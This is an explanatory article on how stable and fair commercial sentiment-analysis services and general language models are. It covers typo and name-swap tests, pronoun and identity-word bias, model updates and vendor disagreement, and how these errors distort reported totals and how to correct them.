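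A failing pair also need not be evidence of gender bias. In one example, a reviewer calls a film "a piece of crap" but gives it a score of 10, and one model's label depends on whether the character is called Benedetto or Elaisha. The review is presumably close to the cut-off, where almost any change could alter its label. The two names also differ in more than gender. If replacing Benedetto with another man's name would change the label too, the failure reflects variation between names rather than gender bias. BiasFinder compares only men with women, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

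The edits were mostly sound. Two native speakers of English rated samples of the edited texts for fluency on a scale of 1 to 3. BiasFinder's gender swaps averaged 2.61, compared with 2.03 for MT-NLP's. Swaps between names from different countries got the maximum of 3. Occupation swaps averaged only 1.77, because the program produced phrases like "secretary of the tour car" from a review that mentioned a driver. BiasFinder's count of 723,416 failing pairs for occupation on film reviews is therefore much less reliable than its figures for gender.

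### What is known about the commercial services

The best evidence on commercial services comes from the CheckList study's test of names, in which Google's service had the highest failure rate, 15.1%. The test did not compare groups of names, so it does not show whether any service consistently favoured men's names over women's, or European American names over African American ones.

Two years before that test, the Motherboard article described genders and people's names as "reliably neutral" in Google's service. The findings are compatible because Motherboard's reporter tried short, simple sentences, whose scores are less likely than those of real tweets to be near a cut-off.

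*ASTRAEA*, by Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay, tests the fairness of software, including commercial software, with metamorphic testing, the general method behind invariance tests. The program generates sentences from a grammar, a set of rules that specifies which words can fill each position. It replaces one word for a person with another, checks whether the output changes, and then concentrates on the words that caused the most failures. Google's service scored "The CEO feels enraged" at −0.7 and "The cleaner feels enraged" at +0.6. Both sentences are negative, and the 1.3-point gap covers almost two thirds of Google's scale. In another example, a sentiment system rated "I saw Tia in the market" negative and the same sentence about Mark neutral.

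Overall, about 18% of their 573,000 tests failed. That figure pools 18 systems and three language tasks, only one of which was sentiment analysis, so it is not a failure rate for Google. *Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2020) likewise reports thousands of violations in popular language software, including commercial products, but a customer cannot work out from that total how often one vendor's service fails.

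No known study reports the average difference in score between "she" and "he" versions of real reviews on each of the four vendors' services, which is the figure a customer would most want. A customer could measure it on 1,000 matched pairs made from their own reviews, for the price of 2,000 requests. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average would have a standard error of 0.1/√1000 = 0.003, small enough to detect a consistent difference of 0.01.

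Customers can also reduce the effect without access to the model. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest scoring several versions of a text with different names and using the average. Averaging removes much of the variation between names, and if the versions mention men and women equally often, it also removes differences due to gender. Analysing ten versions of each review would cost ten times as much.

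### "They" and newer pronouns

These gender tests all compare women with men. People who identify as neither often use the singular "they", and some use newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". No known study has tested a commercial sentiment service with any of these pronouns.

Sentiment services probably handle some pronouns less reliably than others. According to *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), gender-neutral and newer pronouns remain rare in training data, and language software handles them less accurately than "he" and "she". *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) found that the nearest neighbours of "xe" in word embeddings were acronyms and those of "ze" were Polish words. The embeddings had not captured that these words are pronouns, so a sentiment model built on them would start without the information that "xe" and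 "ze" refer to people.

The same paper compares words for men and women with words such as "genderqueer", measuring how closely each group is associated with pleasant and unpleasant words. The score was 0.916, which the authors regard as large; zero would mean no difference between the groups. The test had to rely partly on such nouns and adjectives because the embeddings represented the new pronouns badly, so it provides little evidence of how "xe" alone would affect a sentiment score.

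In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), changing only the pronoun in a prompt sometimes changed the sentiment of a language model's response. Scoring a finished review is a different task, and a classifier may not behave the same way.

"They" also makes matched pairs harder to construct. Changing "He was furious about the delay" to "They were furious about the delay" also changes the verb, and "they" could refer to several people. The label should still be negative, but a small change in score could come from the apparent number of people. A tester could avoid this by adding a sentence that makes clear that "they" is one person, and changing only the pronoun in that sentence between versions.

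### "I'm gay" and "I'm straight"

The best-known case of bias in a commercial sentiment service involved identity words. In October 2017, a Motherboard reporter entered simple statements into Google's service. It rated "I'm Christian" as positive and "I'm a Sikh" as more positive, but "I'm a Jew" as slightly negative. It rated a statement about being a dog as neutral and one about being homosexual as negative.

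Other outlets repeated the story with somewhat different numbers. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) gives 0 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual". PinkNews' *Google's new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* gives 0.1 for "I'm straight", −0.4 for "I'm homosexual", −0.2 for "gay people" and −0.1 for "gay bar". Engadget notes that Motherboard had used a fuller version of the service than the free online demonstration, which may explain the difference. In both articles, "I'm straight" scores higher than the phrases containing "gay" or "homosexual".

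A Google spokesperson told Motherboard that the results were an example of the company failing to avoid bias, and said "we are sorry". Google promised to correct this case and to improve its models more broadly.

Two years later, Google's service rated every identity sentence in the CheckList study neutral. This is consistent with a correction but does not prove one. With a cut-off of −0.25, "I'm gay", which scored −0.2 in 2017, would have counted as neutral even then, and only "I'm homosexual" would have been negative.

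Swapping an identity word differs somewhat from swapping a pronoun. "Gay" and "Jew" describe a person, whereas "she" and "he" only refer to one. The identity words are also less common and occur disproportionately in abuse and in texts about discrimination, while the pronouns occur in texts on every subject. A model can easily learn to associate the hostility of those texts with the identity words themselves. Changing "I'm gay" to "I'm straight" also changes a fact about the writer, whereas two names can serve equally well in a thank-you note. Neither statement expresses a negative attitude, however, so the difference in Google's scores was still an error.

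Score differences are harder to interpret for some disability terms than for "she" and "he", which have no negative meaning that could explain a difference. Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, put disability terms into ten templates and sent the sentences to Google's service and three freely available tools. For the template about the parents of a child, Google's average score was −0.40 with clinical terms such as "hearing loss", "attention deficit disorder" and "depression", 0.00 with everyday terms such as "deaf" and "blind", and −0.02 with ordinary adjectives such as "tall". "Loss", "deficit" and "depression" are negative words in most other contexts, and a reader might reasonably find a sentence about a child with depression sad.

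*Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023), a larger version of the study, compared template sentences containing these words with sentences that named no group. Clinical terms lowered Google's score by a statistically significant average of 0.04. But ordinary adjectives, this time "good", "new", "great", "big" and "high", lowered it by 0.05, so the templates give little evidence that the disability terms in particular caused the drop. Sentences from Reddit and Twitter gave clearer evidence. When clinical terms replaced "disability" or "disabled" in these sentences, Google's average score was −0.09, compared with −0.03 for the ordinary adjectives and −0.01 for terms such as "non-disabled". When the researchers removed the words for groups, the scores were neutral, which suggests that the model was reacting to the terms and not to the conversations around them.

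## Sentiment scores from general language models

A customer can also get a sentiment label by sending a text and a written instruction to a general language model, such as GPT or Claude. Microsoft will retire its sentiment service on March 31, 2029, and recommends that customers use the general language models in Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, for existing work and all new projects. According to *Diff Insight Report* (2026), an automated summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation, the company added the retirement notice on March 30, 2026.

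Customers therefore have until 2029 to find out whether the replacement handles typos, stray spaces and changed names better. They can't learn this from the failure rates in the CheckList study, which describe the hosted services as they were in 2019 and 2020.

### Which services remain

Microsoft is the only one of the four vendors known to have set an end date. It now lists sentiment analysis as a legacy capability and supports only the latest version of the model, so customers can no longer stay on a dated version. Before that, on January 10, 2025, it retired a trial feature that let customers train a sentiment model on their own examples. It said it would give priority to custom features built on generative AI.

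AWS closed Amazon Comprehend's topic modeling, event detection and prompt safety classification to new customers on April 30, 2026. In *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change*, the company suggests language models on its Bedrock platform as a replacement for the first two. It has not closed sentiment analysis, which it still listed among Comprehend's functions that July.

Google Cloud also still listed sentiment analysis alongside its Gemini models in July 2026. It has ended a separate product for training custom sentiment models. Customers could use their existing custom models until June 15, 2025, and Google Cloud directs them to Gemini.

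Google Cloud's *Natural Language release notes* for August 28, 2023 announce version 2 of Google's ready-made service, then in public preview, with a new sentiment model based on PaLM, a large language model. The moderation function that *Lost in Moderation* examined also moved to PaLM. Customers of version 2 get results from a PaLM-based model without writing any instructions. The CheckList results for Google came from an earlier model, and no known invariance test covers version 2.

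IBM still offered sentiment analysis in August 2026, though it labeled it "Beta". Its free plan allows 30,000 items a month, which should be ample for testing a thousand matched pairs of short reviews.

### How an instruction becomes a label

In *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT in a general message that it was a model trained to detect the sentiment of product reviews. In a second message, they asked whether the attached review was positive, negative or neutral, and told the model to return a single word.

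The model splits the instruction and the review into tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The customer's program then looks for the label in that answer.

General language models have a clear advantage with misspelled text because they have learned from far more writing than classifiers trained on product reviews, and that writing contains many typing errors. In "I ate this hotel, never again", a good model can often infer from the odd verb and the words "never again" that the writer probably meant "hate".

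An instruction can also settle questions that a hosted service leaves open, such as whether "He hated the flight" should count as a complaint.

The disadvantage of general models is that they answer in ordinary text. In Microsoft's *Understand text analysis in Foundry*, a training unit, a general model describes a glowing review as "strongly positive" and adds an explanation. A program that expects only "positive", "negative" or "neutral" has to handle both the extra word and the explanation. Microsoft's old service can also label a document "mixed", whereas the instruction that Ouyang and colleagues used allows only the other three labels, even for a review that contains both praise and complaints.

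Numeric scores are a bigger problem because a general model generates them the same way it generates any other text. If it is asked for a score and writes "0.85", that number may not match the probability it gave to the label.

The confidence scores that a language model writes out can depend heavily on the request. Under AWS's sample instruction for event detection, for example, the model must give confidence scores, most of them within a specified range, usually 0.95 to 0.999. A model that follows the instruction cannot give a confidence of 0.6 for the word that signals an event, however doubtful the case. Sentiment scores requested in this way would be useless for finding uncertain results. Token probabilities, if the vendor makes them available, are a better basis for an invariance test than written scores.

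### The same text, two answers

The vendor's software usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. If the model gives token *i* a raw score zᵢ, the probability of picking it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all the tokens the model could pick. A lower temperature favours the most probable token more strongly. At a temperature of zero, the formula no longer applies and the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

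Suppose a model run at a temperature of 1 has a 60% chance of labelling a review "positive" and a 40% chance of labelling it "neutral". If a customer sends the review twice, the two labels will differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. Now suppose a typo reverses the chances, to 40% and 60%. The original and the edited review will get different labels with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. A tester who sends each version once is therefore only slightly more likely to see the label change than one who sends the original twice, even though the typo lowers the chance of "positive" by 20 percentage points.

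At a temperature of zero, the model would always label the original positive and the edited version neutral, which makes the effect obvious. But as with cut-offs, a typo that lowered the chance of "positive" only from 51% to 49% would also change the label every time.

Ouyang and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could respond differently to the same input even at a temperature of zero. They attribute this to a mixture-of-experts design, in which different parts of the model process different tokens and each part can handle only a limited number. If the system processes several customers' texts together, one customer's tokens can use up capacity that another's would have used, so the result may depend on which other texts arrived at that moment.

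That explanation is plausible but unproven, since OpenAI had not published the design of these models. The paper's evidence is also thin. The illustration shows ChatGPT giving two devices different answers at the same time, but its temperature was not public, so random selection could explain the difference.

A customer can reduce this variation by sending each text several times and taking the most common label, but the gain can be small. For the review above, which has a 60% chance of being labelled "positive", a majority of nine answers would be "positive" only about 73% of the time, at nine times the cost. Repetition helps more with texts that the model already labels fairly consistently.

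### Changes of wording and of model

An instruction can include sample reviews with their labels. Ouyang and colleagues tested ChatGPT with no samples, with one sample, and with one for each of the three labels (positive, neutral and negative). The positive sample was "I love this new phone. It's amazing!!!" On a set of Amazon product reviews, accuracy was slightly better without samples than with all three, mainly because the three samples made ChatGPT worse at recognising positive reviews. A single neutral or negative sample seemed to help.

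These differences deserve little weight. About 90% of the 983 reviews were positive and only 26 were neutral, so a few reviews could determine how well an instruction appeared to handle neutral text. But *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) describes another experiment that points in the same direction, in which samples improved average results in the other tasks but lowered them by 0.67 points in sentiment analysis.

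The model version also affects the scores. Ouyang and colleagues ran the same instruction on Amazon reviews through OpenAI's API in June and December 2023. The December version was worse at recognising neutral reviews and tended to label them positive or negative. A company relying in December on a test from June would have overestimated its ability to identify neutral feedback.

Results from the chat website may not carry over to a company's own program, even when both use the same model. The website adds its own general message and keeps track of the conversation, while the company's program sends only the text the company chooses. So an employee who pastes ten misspelled reviews into a chat window is testing a different system from the one the company will run.

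Customers who choose a fixed version cannot keep it forever. Microsoft retired the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from its cloud on February 13, 2025. It publishes a retirement timetable for other models in Foundry, and the notice can be short. One specialised model from Bayer entered the "legacy" stage on March 16, 2026, with retirement due on July 31, whereas customers of the old sentiment service got three years' notice. Each forced change of model is a reason to repeat the invariance tests, because an instruction that worked well with one version may work less well with the next.

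### ChatGPT with one altered word

Ouyang and colleagues also measured ChatGPT's accuracy before and after four kinds of edit, each confined to one word. They used the Amazon reviews, which averaged about 50 words, and film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which averaged 19. Each text had one of three labels. For the Amazon reviews, the correct label came from the star rating, with three stars counting as neutral.

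Typo edits swapped, replaced, deleted or inserted a letter. Synonym edits replaced a whole word, using a program that favoured words that strongly influence classifiers. Look-alike edits replaced letters with similar-looking symbols, and sound-alike edits substituted a word with the same pronunciation, such as "ore" for "or". For these last two, the researchers used the sentiment tool VADER to identify the important words.

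Accuracy is in per cent:

| Edit | Amazon reviews | Stanford sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 80.6 |
| Typo | 76.4 | 61.3 |
| Synonym | 57.8 | 38.7 |
| Look-alike characters | 65.4 | 74.2 |
| Sound-alike word | 84.5 | 74.2 |

One misspelled word in a 50-word review reduced ChatGPT's accuracy by 13 percentage points. A drop that large makes it hard to accept Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT was robust against all four edits, though weaker against synonyms.

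The figures need caution, though. The paper lists 1,101 Stanford sentences, but no whole number of correct answers out of 1,101 matches any of the published two-decimal accuracies that round to 61.3%, 38.7% and 74.2%. All the accuracies in that column fit 31 sentences exactly, with 25 correct before editing and 19, 12, 23 and 23 afterwards. If the test did use 31 sentences, the typos reduced the number of correct answers by six, and the true loss in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 36 percentage points. The edited Amazon results don't fit the stated 983 reviews either, so the researchers probably left some out.

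ChatGPT's starting accuracy on the Amazon reviews was slightly lower than that of a program that always answers "positive". Such a program would have been right for 884 of the 983 reviews, or 89.9%.

Some of the label changes in the published examples are clearer errors than others. Misspelling "short" as "shoAt" in a sentence praising a film's jabs as "short, carefully placed and dead-center" changed the label from positive to negative, which is plainly wrong because the rest of the praise is intact. Replacing "fabric" with "cloth" in "a fabric of complex ideas" changed the label from positive to neutral, which is easier to excuse because the edit spoils the metaphor. In "one long string of cliches", look-alike letters in "one" changed the label from neutral to negative. The paper presents this as a successful attack, but most readers would say the edit corrected ChatGPT's mistake.

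The 13-point loss isn't comparable with Microsoft's 5.6% failure rate for typos in the CheckList study, so the two figures don't show that the old service was better. CheckList counted how often typos changed the result on airline tweets, whereas Ouyang and colleagues measured accuracy on product reviews and used four kinds of typo. They also don't say whether they took the first typo that came up or tried several until one worked, which could make a large difference.

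### Instructions to ignore typos and names

One remedy, unavailable with the older services, is to tell a general model which features of the text to disregard. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested this in 2023. They wrote an instruction for each ability in four sets of tests, including the CheckList tests for sentiment. One instruction was that nationality should be irrelevant to a sentence's sentiment, and others covered people's names and locations. There were 144 instructions in all, in a handwritten version and a version written by ChatGPT.

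Seven models received the instructions. Five came from Google's Flan-T5 family and ranged from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The others were Zephyr, with 7 billion parameters, and the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Microsoft has since retired.

The main score combined a model's result on ordinary data, *d*, with its average pass rate on the special tests, *s*:

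G = 2ds / (d + s).

A model with 90% on ordinary data and 60% on the tests would score 72%, below the simple average of 75%. The formula penalises a model that does well on only one of the two.

The instructions lowered the average score of the three smallest models, with up to 780 million parameters, and raised it for the larger ones. ChatGPT improved most consistently, on four of five data sets. Small models apparently could not use a long list of rules, which may just have interfered with their performance on the task.

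Luz de Araujo and Roth also tested whether instructions can help with abilities they don't mention. For each test, they removed the rule that applied to it and kept the others. The larger models still improved somewhat on abilities whose rule was missing. This is encouraging, because no customer will think of every harmless edit. The sentiment rules, for example, covered the names of people and places but not those of organisations.

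Asking ChatGPT to state the relevant rule and explain its reasoning before giving a label usually made the results worse. It identified the right rule more often than chance, but doing so was only weakly related to whether it passed the test.

The scores are averages over many abilities and several tasks, so they do not show how many sentiment labels an instruction about typos would correct. The experiment supports trying such an instruction and comparing the results with those from the same request without it. Newer models follow instructions much better than those of 2023, so the instruction may be more effective now, or less necessary if the models already ignore typos.

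### Comparing an old service with a current model

*FLUKE* and the tests by Cho and colleagues covered general language models, but they do not settle the choice Microsoft's customers face, because they used different texts and defined failure differently from the CheckList study.

The CheckList rule is awkward to apply to a general model because the rule depends partly on how far the probability moves. A model that returns a single word gives no probability, so a tester has to count every changed label, including those that CheckList would excuse. This stricter count would make the general model look worse than a hosted service judged by the original rule on the same texts. A fair comparison would count changed labels for both.

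No known study has run the same edited texts through a hosted sentiment service and a current general model and counted failures in the same way. It is therefore unclear how much switching from the service to the model would reduce failures caused by typos, stray spaces, invisible characters, names or pronouns. Today's models are far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023 and probably recover misspelled words more often. Capability is a weaker predictor of how they handle names and pronouns, where failures come from learned associations rather than from misunderstanding the writer.

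Microsoft's customers can compare the old service with a general language model while the old service is still running. They could take 500 of their own reviews, make one edit to each, and send the originals and edited versions to both systems on the same day. Sending the originals a second time would show how often labels change without an edit. If the general model changes 6% of its labels after the edit but 4% when nothing has changed, the edit accounts for only about two percentage points of the failure rate. The other four points still affect the customer's results.

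## What unstable scores do to the conclusions drawn from them

If a typo makes a service label a complaint as positive, and the service also labels someone else's praise as negative, the two mistakes cancel out for a manager who only wants to know what share of the month's reviews were positive. The first mistake still matters to the customer who complained. According to *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a competition in estimating such shares, most applications of tweet sentiment need the totals, not the labels of individual tweets.

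### When errors cancel out

Suppose a hotel chain has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and its sentiment service would label them all correctly if nobody made typing errors. Typos then flip some of the labels:

| Labels that flip | Positive labels | Reported share positive | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50% | 0 |
| 10% of positive, 10% of negative | 900 + 100 = 1,000 | 50% | 200 |
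| 2% of positive, 10% of negative | 980 + 100 = 1,080 | 54% | 120 |

The last row has fewer wrong labels than the row above it, but its total is less accurate because the error in the total depends on the difference between the number of flips in each direction. A failure rate like those in the CheckList study does not show this difference.

Equal flip rates cancel out only when the reviews are evenly split. If 1,600 of the 2,000 reviews are positive and 10% of each kind flip, the service loses 160 positive labels and gains 40, and the chain reports 74% instead of 80%. In general, let p be the true share of positive reviews, a the share of positive reviews that the service labels positive, and b the share of negative reviews that it labels positive. Then

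reported share = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

If a service labels 90% of positive texts and 10% of negative texts as positive, a rise in the true share of positive texts from 50% to 80% appears as a rise from 50% to 74%. The direction is right, but the measured increase is a fifth smaller than the true one.

Label changes are less likely to cancel out when a service has a third label, neutral. If a typo hides the only opinion word in a review, the service will tend to label the review neutral, whether it was praise or a complaint. Few neutral reviews will become positive or negative to offset this.

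### Errors that follow a group

Errors tied to a group, such as consistently higher scores for text with one pronoun, do not average out. Suppose guests at a chain's airport hotel mostly write on their phones, so 60% of their complaints contain a typo, compared with 20% at its beach resort. If a typo makes the service miss a complaint one time in ten, it will miss 6% of the airport hotel's complaints and 2% of the resort's. The airport hotel will look better than it should, however many reviews the chain collects.

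Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, measured a gap of this type between male and female authors. They used 1,711,514 posts from TalkLife, a social media platform where people tag each post with their own mood. They could therefore compare a classifier's label with what the author reported feeling, whereas most tests compare it with a stranger's reading of the text.

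The researchers first counted how often a classifier called a post positive when its author had chosen a negative mood, or the reverse. For trained classifiers and word lists, this error rate was significantly higher for men in all 18 comparisons of positive and negative sentiment. It was also higher for men in 115 of 144 comparisons of single moods, and never significantly higher for women. Nine language models showed the same pattern, but the researchers treat that result as exploratory because their registered plan did not include it.

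To see what this does to a comparison, suppose that the same share of women and men express a feeling. A classifier misses a share e of the women's posts and e + d of the men's. The feeling will then seem more common among women by

(1 − e) / (1 − (e + d)) − 1.

With e = 0.30 and d = 0.05, the false difference between an all-female group and an all-male group is 0.70/0.65 − 1, or about 7.7%. If one group is 40% male and the other 60%, the classifier detects 68% of the posts from the first and 67% from the second, and the false difference falls to 1.5%.

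Smirnov and colleagues' own error rates produced a false difference above 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood, and the largest was 50%. Averaged across models, the false difference was 3.8% for "annoyed" and 4.1% for "frustrated", but 16.6% for "furious" and 23.7% for "excited". False differences may therefore be less of a problem for a company that tracks mild complaints than for one that tracks enthusiasm.

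Some of the gap may come from the people who label training data. In a separate collection of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, human readers picked the wrong emotion in 27.8% of judgements when the author was a man and 23.6% when the author was a woman.

The study concerns who wrote a text, so it does not measure the effect of replacing "he" with "she" in a review. To protect users' privacy, the researchers ran every model locally and tested no hosted services. A customer of Google or Amazon therefore cannot take e and d from this study.

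Scores with high overall accuracy can still lead to wrong conclusions. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) examines Perspective, a service from Google's parent company that scores how toxic a comment is. Perspective was 92% accurate on 448,000 comments from news sites, but it was more likely to mislabel a comment as toxic if the writer mentioned their own race or ethnicity. A standard statistical analysis found a small negative link between a comment's likes and its toxicity when it used Perspective's labels, but no detectable link when it used human labels.

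### Different vendors, different totals

In *Engineers, Aware! Commercial Tools Disagree on Social Media Sentiment*, Jung, Salminen and Jansen (2022) ran 5,880 news stories, 60,000 social media comments on those stories, and 15,000 film reviews through sentiment services from Microsoft, IBM, Google and Amazon. All four services gave the same label to 46.6% of the news material and 85.4% of the film reviews, or 48.1% overall.

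Both figures depend on how the researchers handled the labels. They left out any text that Microsoft or Amazon labelled mixed, which left only 2,230 film reviews and probably removed most of the difficult ones. They counted a Google score as neutral only if it was exactly zero, so a score of 0.1 became positive. That score would be neutral under the cut-offs of ±0.25 that Ermakova and colleagues used, so some of the disagreement on news comes from how the scores were converted to labels.

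For a customer, the totals are more telling. This is the percentage of comments that each service labelled negative:

| Comments on | Amazon | Google | IBM | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44.6 | 60.2 | 53.6 | 44.0 |
| Instagram | 44.0 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| Twitter | 44.6 | 60.6 | 55.8 | 45.3 |
| YouTube | 56.3 | 71.3 | 63.8 | 50.3 |

All four services rank YouTube as the most negative platform, but they disagree on how negative it is. Microsoft's service rates half of the YouTube comments as negative, while Google's rates 71% as negative. A company that scored Instagram with Google's service and YouTube with Microsoft's would conclude that Instagram was the more negative of the two.

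The news comments had no human labels to show which total was closest. The airline tweets that Ermakova and colleagues used did have human labels, and the totals can be calculated from the published error rates. For every 100 tweets that people had labelled negative, IBM's service labelled 101 tweets negative, Google's 86, Amazon's 65 and Microsoft's 63. IBM's service missed one in eight of the negative tweets but wrongly labelled about as many others negative, so its total was almost exact. An airline could have relied on that total in a report, but if it had used the labels to choose which tweets to answer, it could have left many angry passengers without a reply.

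Jung and colleagues suggest using several services and taking the majority label. Their results on film reviews give this some support, since the label was correct 96.9% of the time when all four services agreed. But a second service is only a partial check, because services tend to fail on the same texts. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared services from Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Baidu on 20,000 Yelp reviews. All three were wrong on 2.1% of the reviews. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.2%.

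### When the vendor changes the model

A firm that tracks sentiment from month to month can still see the direction of the trend if the service's error stays constant, but an update to the model can change that error. When Ermakova and colleagues sent the airline tweets to Google again in July 2022, the service produced 74 negative labels for every 100 negative tweets, down from 86 in November 2020. An airline that scored its new tweets each month over that period would have seen measured complaints fall by about 14% even if passengers were as unhappy as before.

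Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) compiled the longest public record of such changes, *HAPI*, by sending the same collections of text to Google, Amazon and Baidu in the spring of 2020, 2021 and 2022. Amazon's accuracy on 25,000 film reviews changed little, from 79.1% to 78.0% and then 78.1%, but on average about 11% of the labels differed between any two of the three years. An update had corrected many errors and introduced slightly more new ones. If nothing changed after 2021, as the steady accuracy from then on suggests, that update altered about 17% of the labels.

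Google's accuracy stayed the same in all three years on all four collections, which is compatible with the change that Ermakova and colleagues found. The collections contain only positive and negative texts, so a test with two labels could miss a shift from negative to neutral. Alternatively, Google may have updated the model after the last test in May 2022.

Jung and colleagues also repeated their test on the news material 16 months after the first round. IBM's service gave 96.1% of the texts the same label as before, Amazon's 68.8%, Google's 62.2% and Microsoft's 54.2%. Microsoft had added a label for uncertain texts between the two rounds, which explains much of its low figure. Google's figure may be low partly because a tiny move away from a score of zero counted as a change of label.

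An update can disrupt a customer's work even when the labels stay the same. Chen and colleagues report that, among film reviews whose label did not change, Amazon's confidence rose by an average of about 8 percentage points between tests. A company that has an employee check every result below 80% confidence would have checked fewer texts after the update, without deciding to.

Microsoft warns on its *model lifecycle* documentation page that results may change between versions. Customers have no older sentiment model to run alongside the new one for comparison.

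Switching to a general language model does not remove the risk. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports hourly checks of 189 online language-model services over more than four months. The study found nine likely changes across 14 services run by the hosting company Fireworks, or 2.2 a year per service. The rate for four services run by Microsoft's Azure was 1.3. Some of these changes may have been to hardware or supporting software, and the study did not test whether any altered sentiment labels.

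### What a customer can do, and what it costs

Most available precautions are cheap. The table uses the prices Ermakova and colleagues reported, about $1.00 per 1,000 texts at Google and $2.64 at IBM, and assumes a person needs 15 seconds to read and label a review.

| Step | Requests | Google | IBM | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance test on 1,000 reviews, with each original sent twice | 3,000 | $3 | $8 | under an hour, to read 100 failures |
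| Five versions of each of 10,000 reviews | 50,000 | $50 | $132 | none |
| A person labels the 1,000 least stable of those reviews | none | – | – | about 4 hours |
| 500 fixed texts, sent every week for a year | 26,000 | $26 | $69 | about 2 hours, once |

An invariance test on the customer's own reviews is the best place to start, since published failure rates come from other people's texts and from models that the vendors may have replaced. A customer who corrects spelling or strips invisible characters before sending reviews to the service should test the cleaned text. The customer should also count the flips in each direction for each group being compared. If 30 labels change from negative to positive and 28 change the other way, the total number of positive labels is fairly safe because it rises by only 2, but if the counts are 50 and 8, it rises by 42.

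Scoring several versions of each review shows how much the overall result depends on incidental details of wording. Suppose a customer scores five versions that differ in typos and names, and the positive share comes out at 51%, 52%, 54%, 54% and 55%. A report should then give the share as 51% to 55%, and should not rank a competitor's 53% as better or worse. The range covers only the edits that the customer tried. If the service misses sarcasm in all five versions, a narrow range will not reveal that error.

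The same results show which reviews a person should read. Automatic sorting is unreliable for reviews whose labels change between versions or whose scores are close to a cut-off. Reading these reviews protects individual customers better than any statistical adjustment, but it will not catch a complaint that the service labels positive in every version with a score far from the cut-off.

To detect updates, a customer must score the same texts each time and keep the old results. If an update changes 8% of labels, as Google's did on the airline tweets, the chance that 50 random texts all keep their labels is 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%. Fifty texts are therefore enough to notice a change of that size, but measuring its effect on accuracy takes several hundred texts with human labels. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that chooses the most informative texts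 from a large labelled collection and so needs up to 90% fewer requests. At these prices the method saves a few dollars, so most customers can do without it.

Customers can detect changes even more cheaply in language models that return token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in return, and compare the average probabilities over time. Hourly checks cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a test based on 100 exam questions. The checks show that something has changed but not whether sentiment labels are better or worse, so the customer still needs the fixed reviews.

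Once an alert shows that the model has changed, a customer who has stored the earlier reviews can rescore them with the new model, at the usual price per text, and redraw the whole trend from its scores. Customers who can choose between versions of a language model can act before they switch. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they write down what the model must do, test the riskiest cases, and hold back any update that fails the tests until someone has reviewed it.

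### Correcting a total

None of this means that a customer needs a perfect service. If the error rates are known, the customer can undo their effect on a total. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) gives the standard correction, which comes from solving the earlier formula for p:

true share = (reported share − b) / (a − b).

In the example where the chain reported 54%, a was 0.98 and b was 0.10. The correction gives (0.54 − 0.10)/(0.98 − 0.10) = 0.50, which is the true share. It does not identify the 120 reviews with the wrong label, so the chain can't use it to decide which reviewers to answer first.

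The customer has to estimate the rates a and b from reviews that people have labelled, and small samples make the correction imprecise. With 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, the corrected share has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, about as large as the error it removes. With 1,000 of each, the margin is just over one point. The rates must also still hold for the new reviews, so the customer has to measure them again if the model is updated or the mix of reviewers changes.

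Comparing groups requires a separate detection rate for each. In the earlier example of men and women, suppose that 10% of each group's posts express a feeling. The classifier finds it in 7.0% of the women's posts and 6.5% of the men's. Dividing by the detection rates of 0.70 and 0.65 gives 10% for both. TeBlunthuis and colleagues apply the same principle to more complicated analyses. Their simulations show that even a biased classifier of modest accuracy can give sound results if the researcher uses suitable human labels to correct its errors. Of the 48 published studies they reviewed, only one reported using any such correction.

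Correction works less well for small differences. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to label texts for 37 research tasks, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with those labels. Without correction, even the best group of models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the rate approached 70% for results close to the usual threshold of statistical significance. Correction methods reduced false findings to the intended level, but the share of real effects that went undetected rose by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone often prevented false findings better than using 100,000 labels from a model. The tasks covered much more than sentiment, and newer models may make fewer errors.

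If a hotel chain's share of positive reviews rises from 54% to 56%, the chain should have people label a sample of reviews from each month before it credits a new manager with the improvement. A rise from 54% to 70% probably reflects happier guests, provided the service still gives a fixed set of test reviews the same labels as before.
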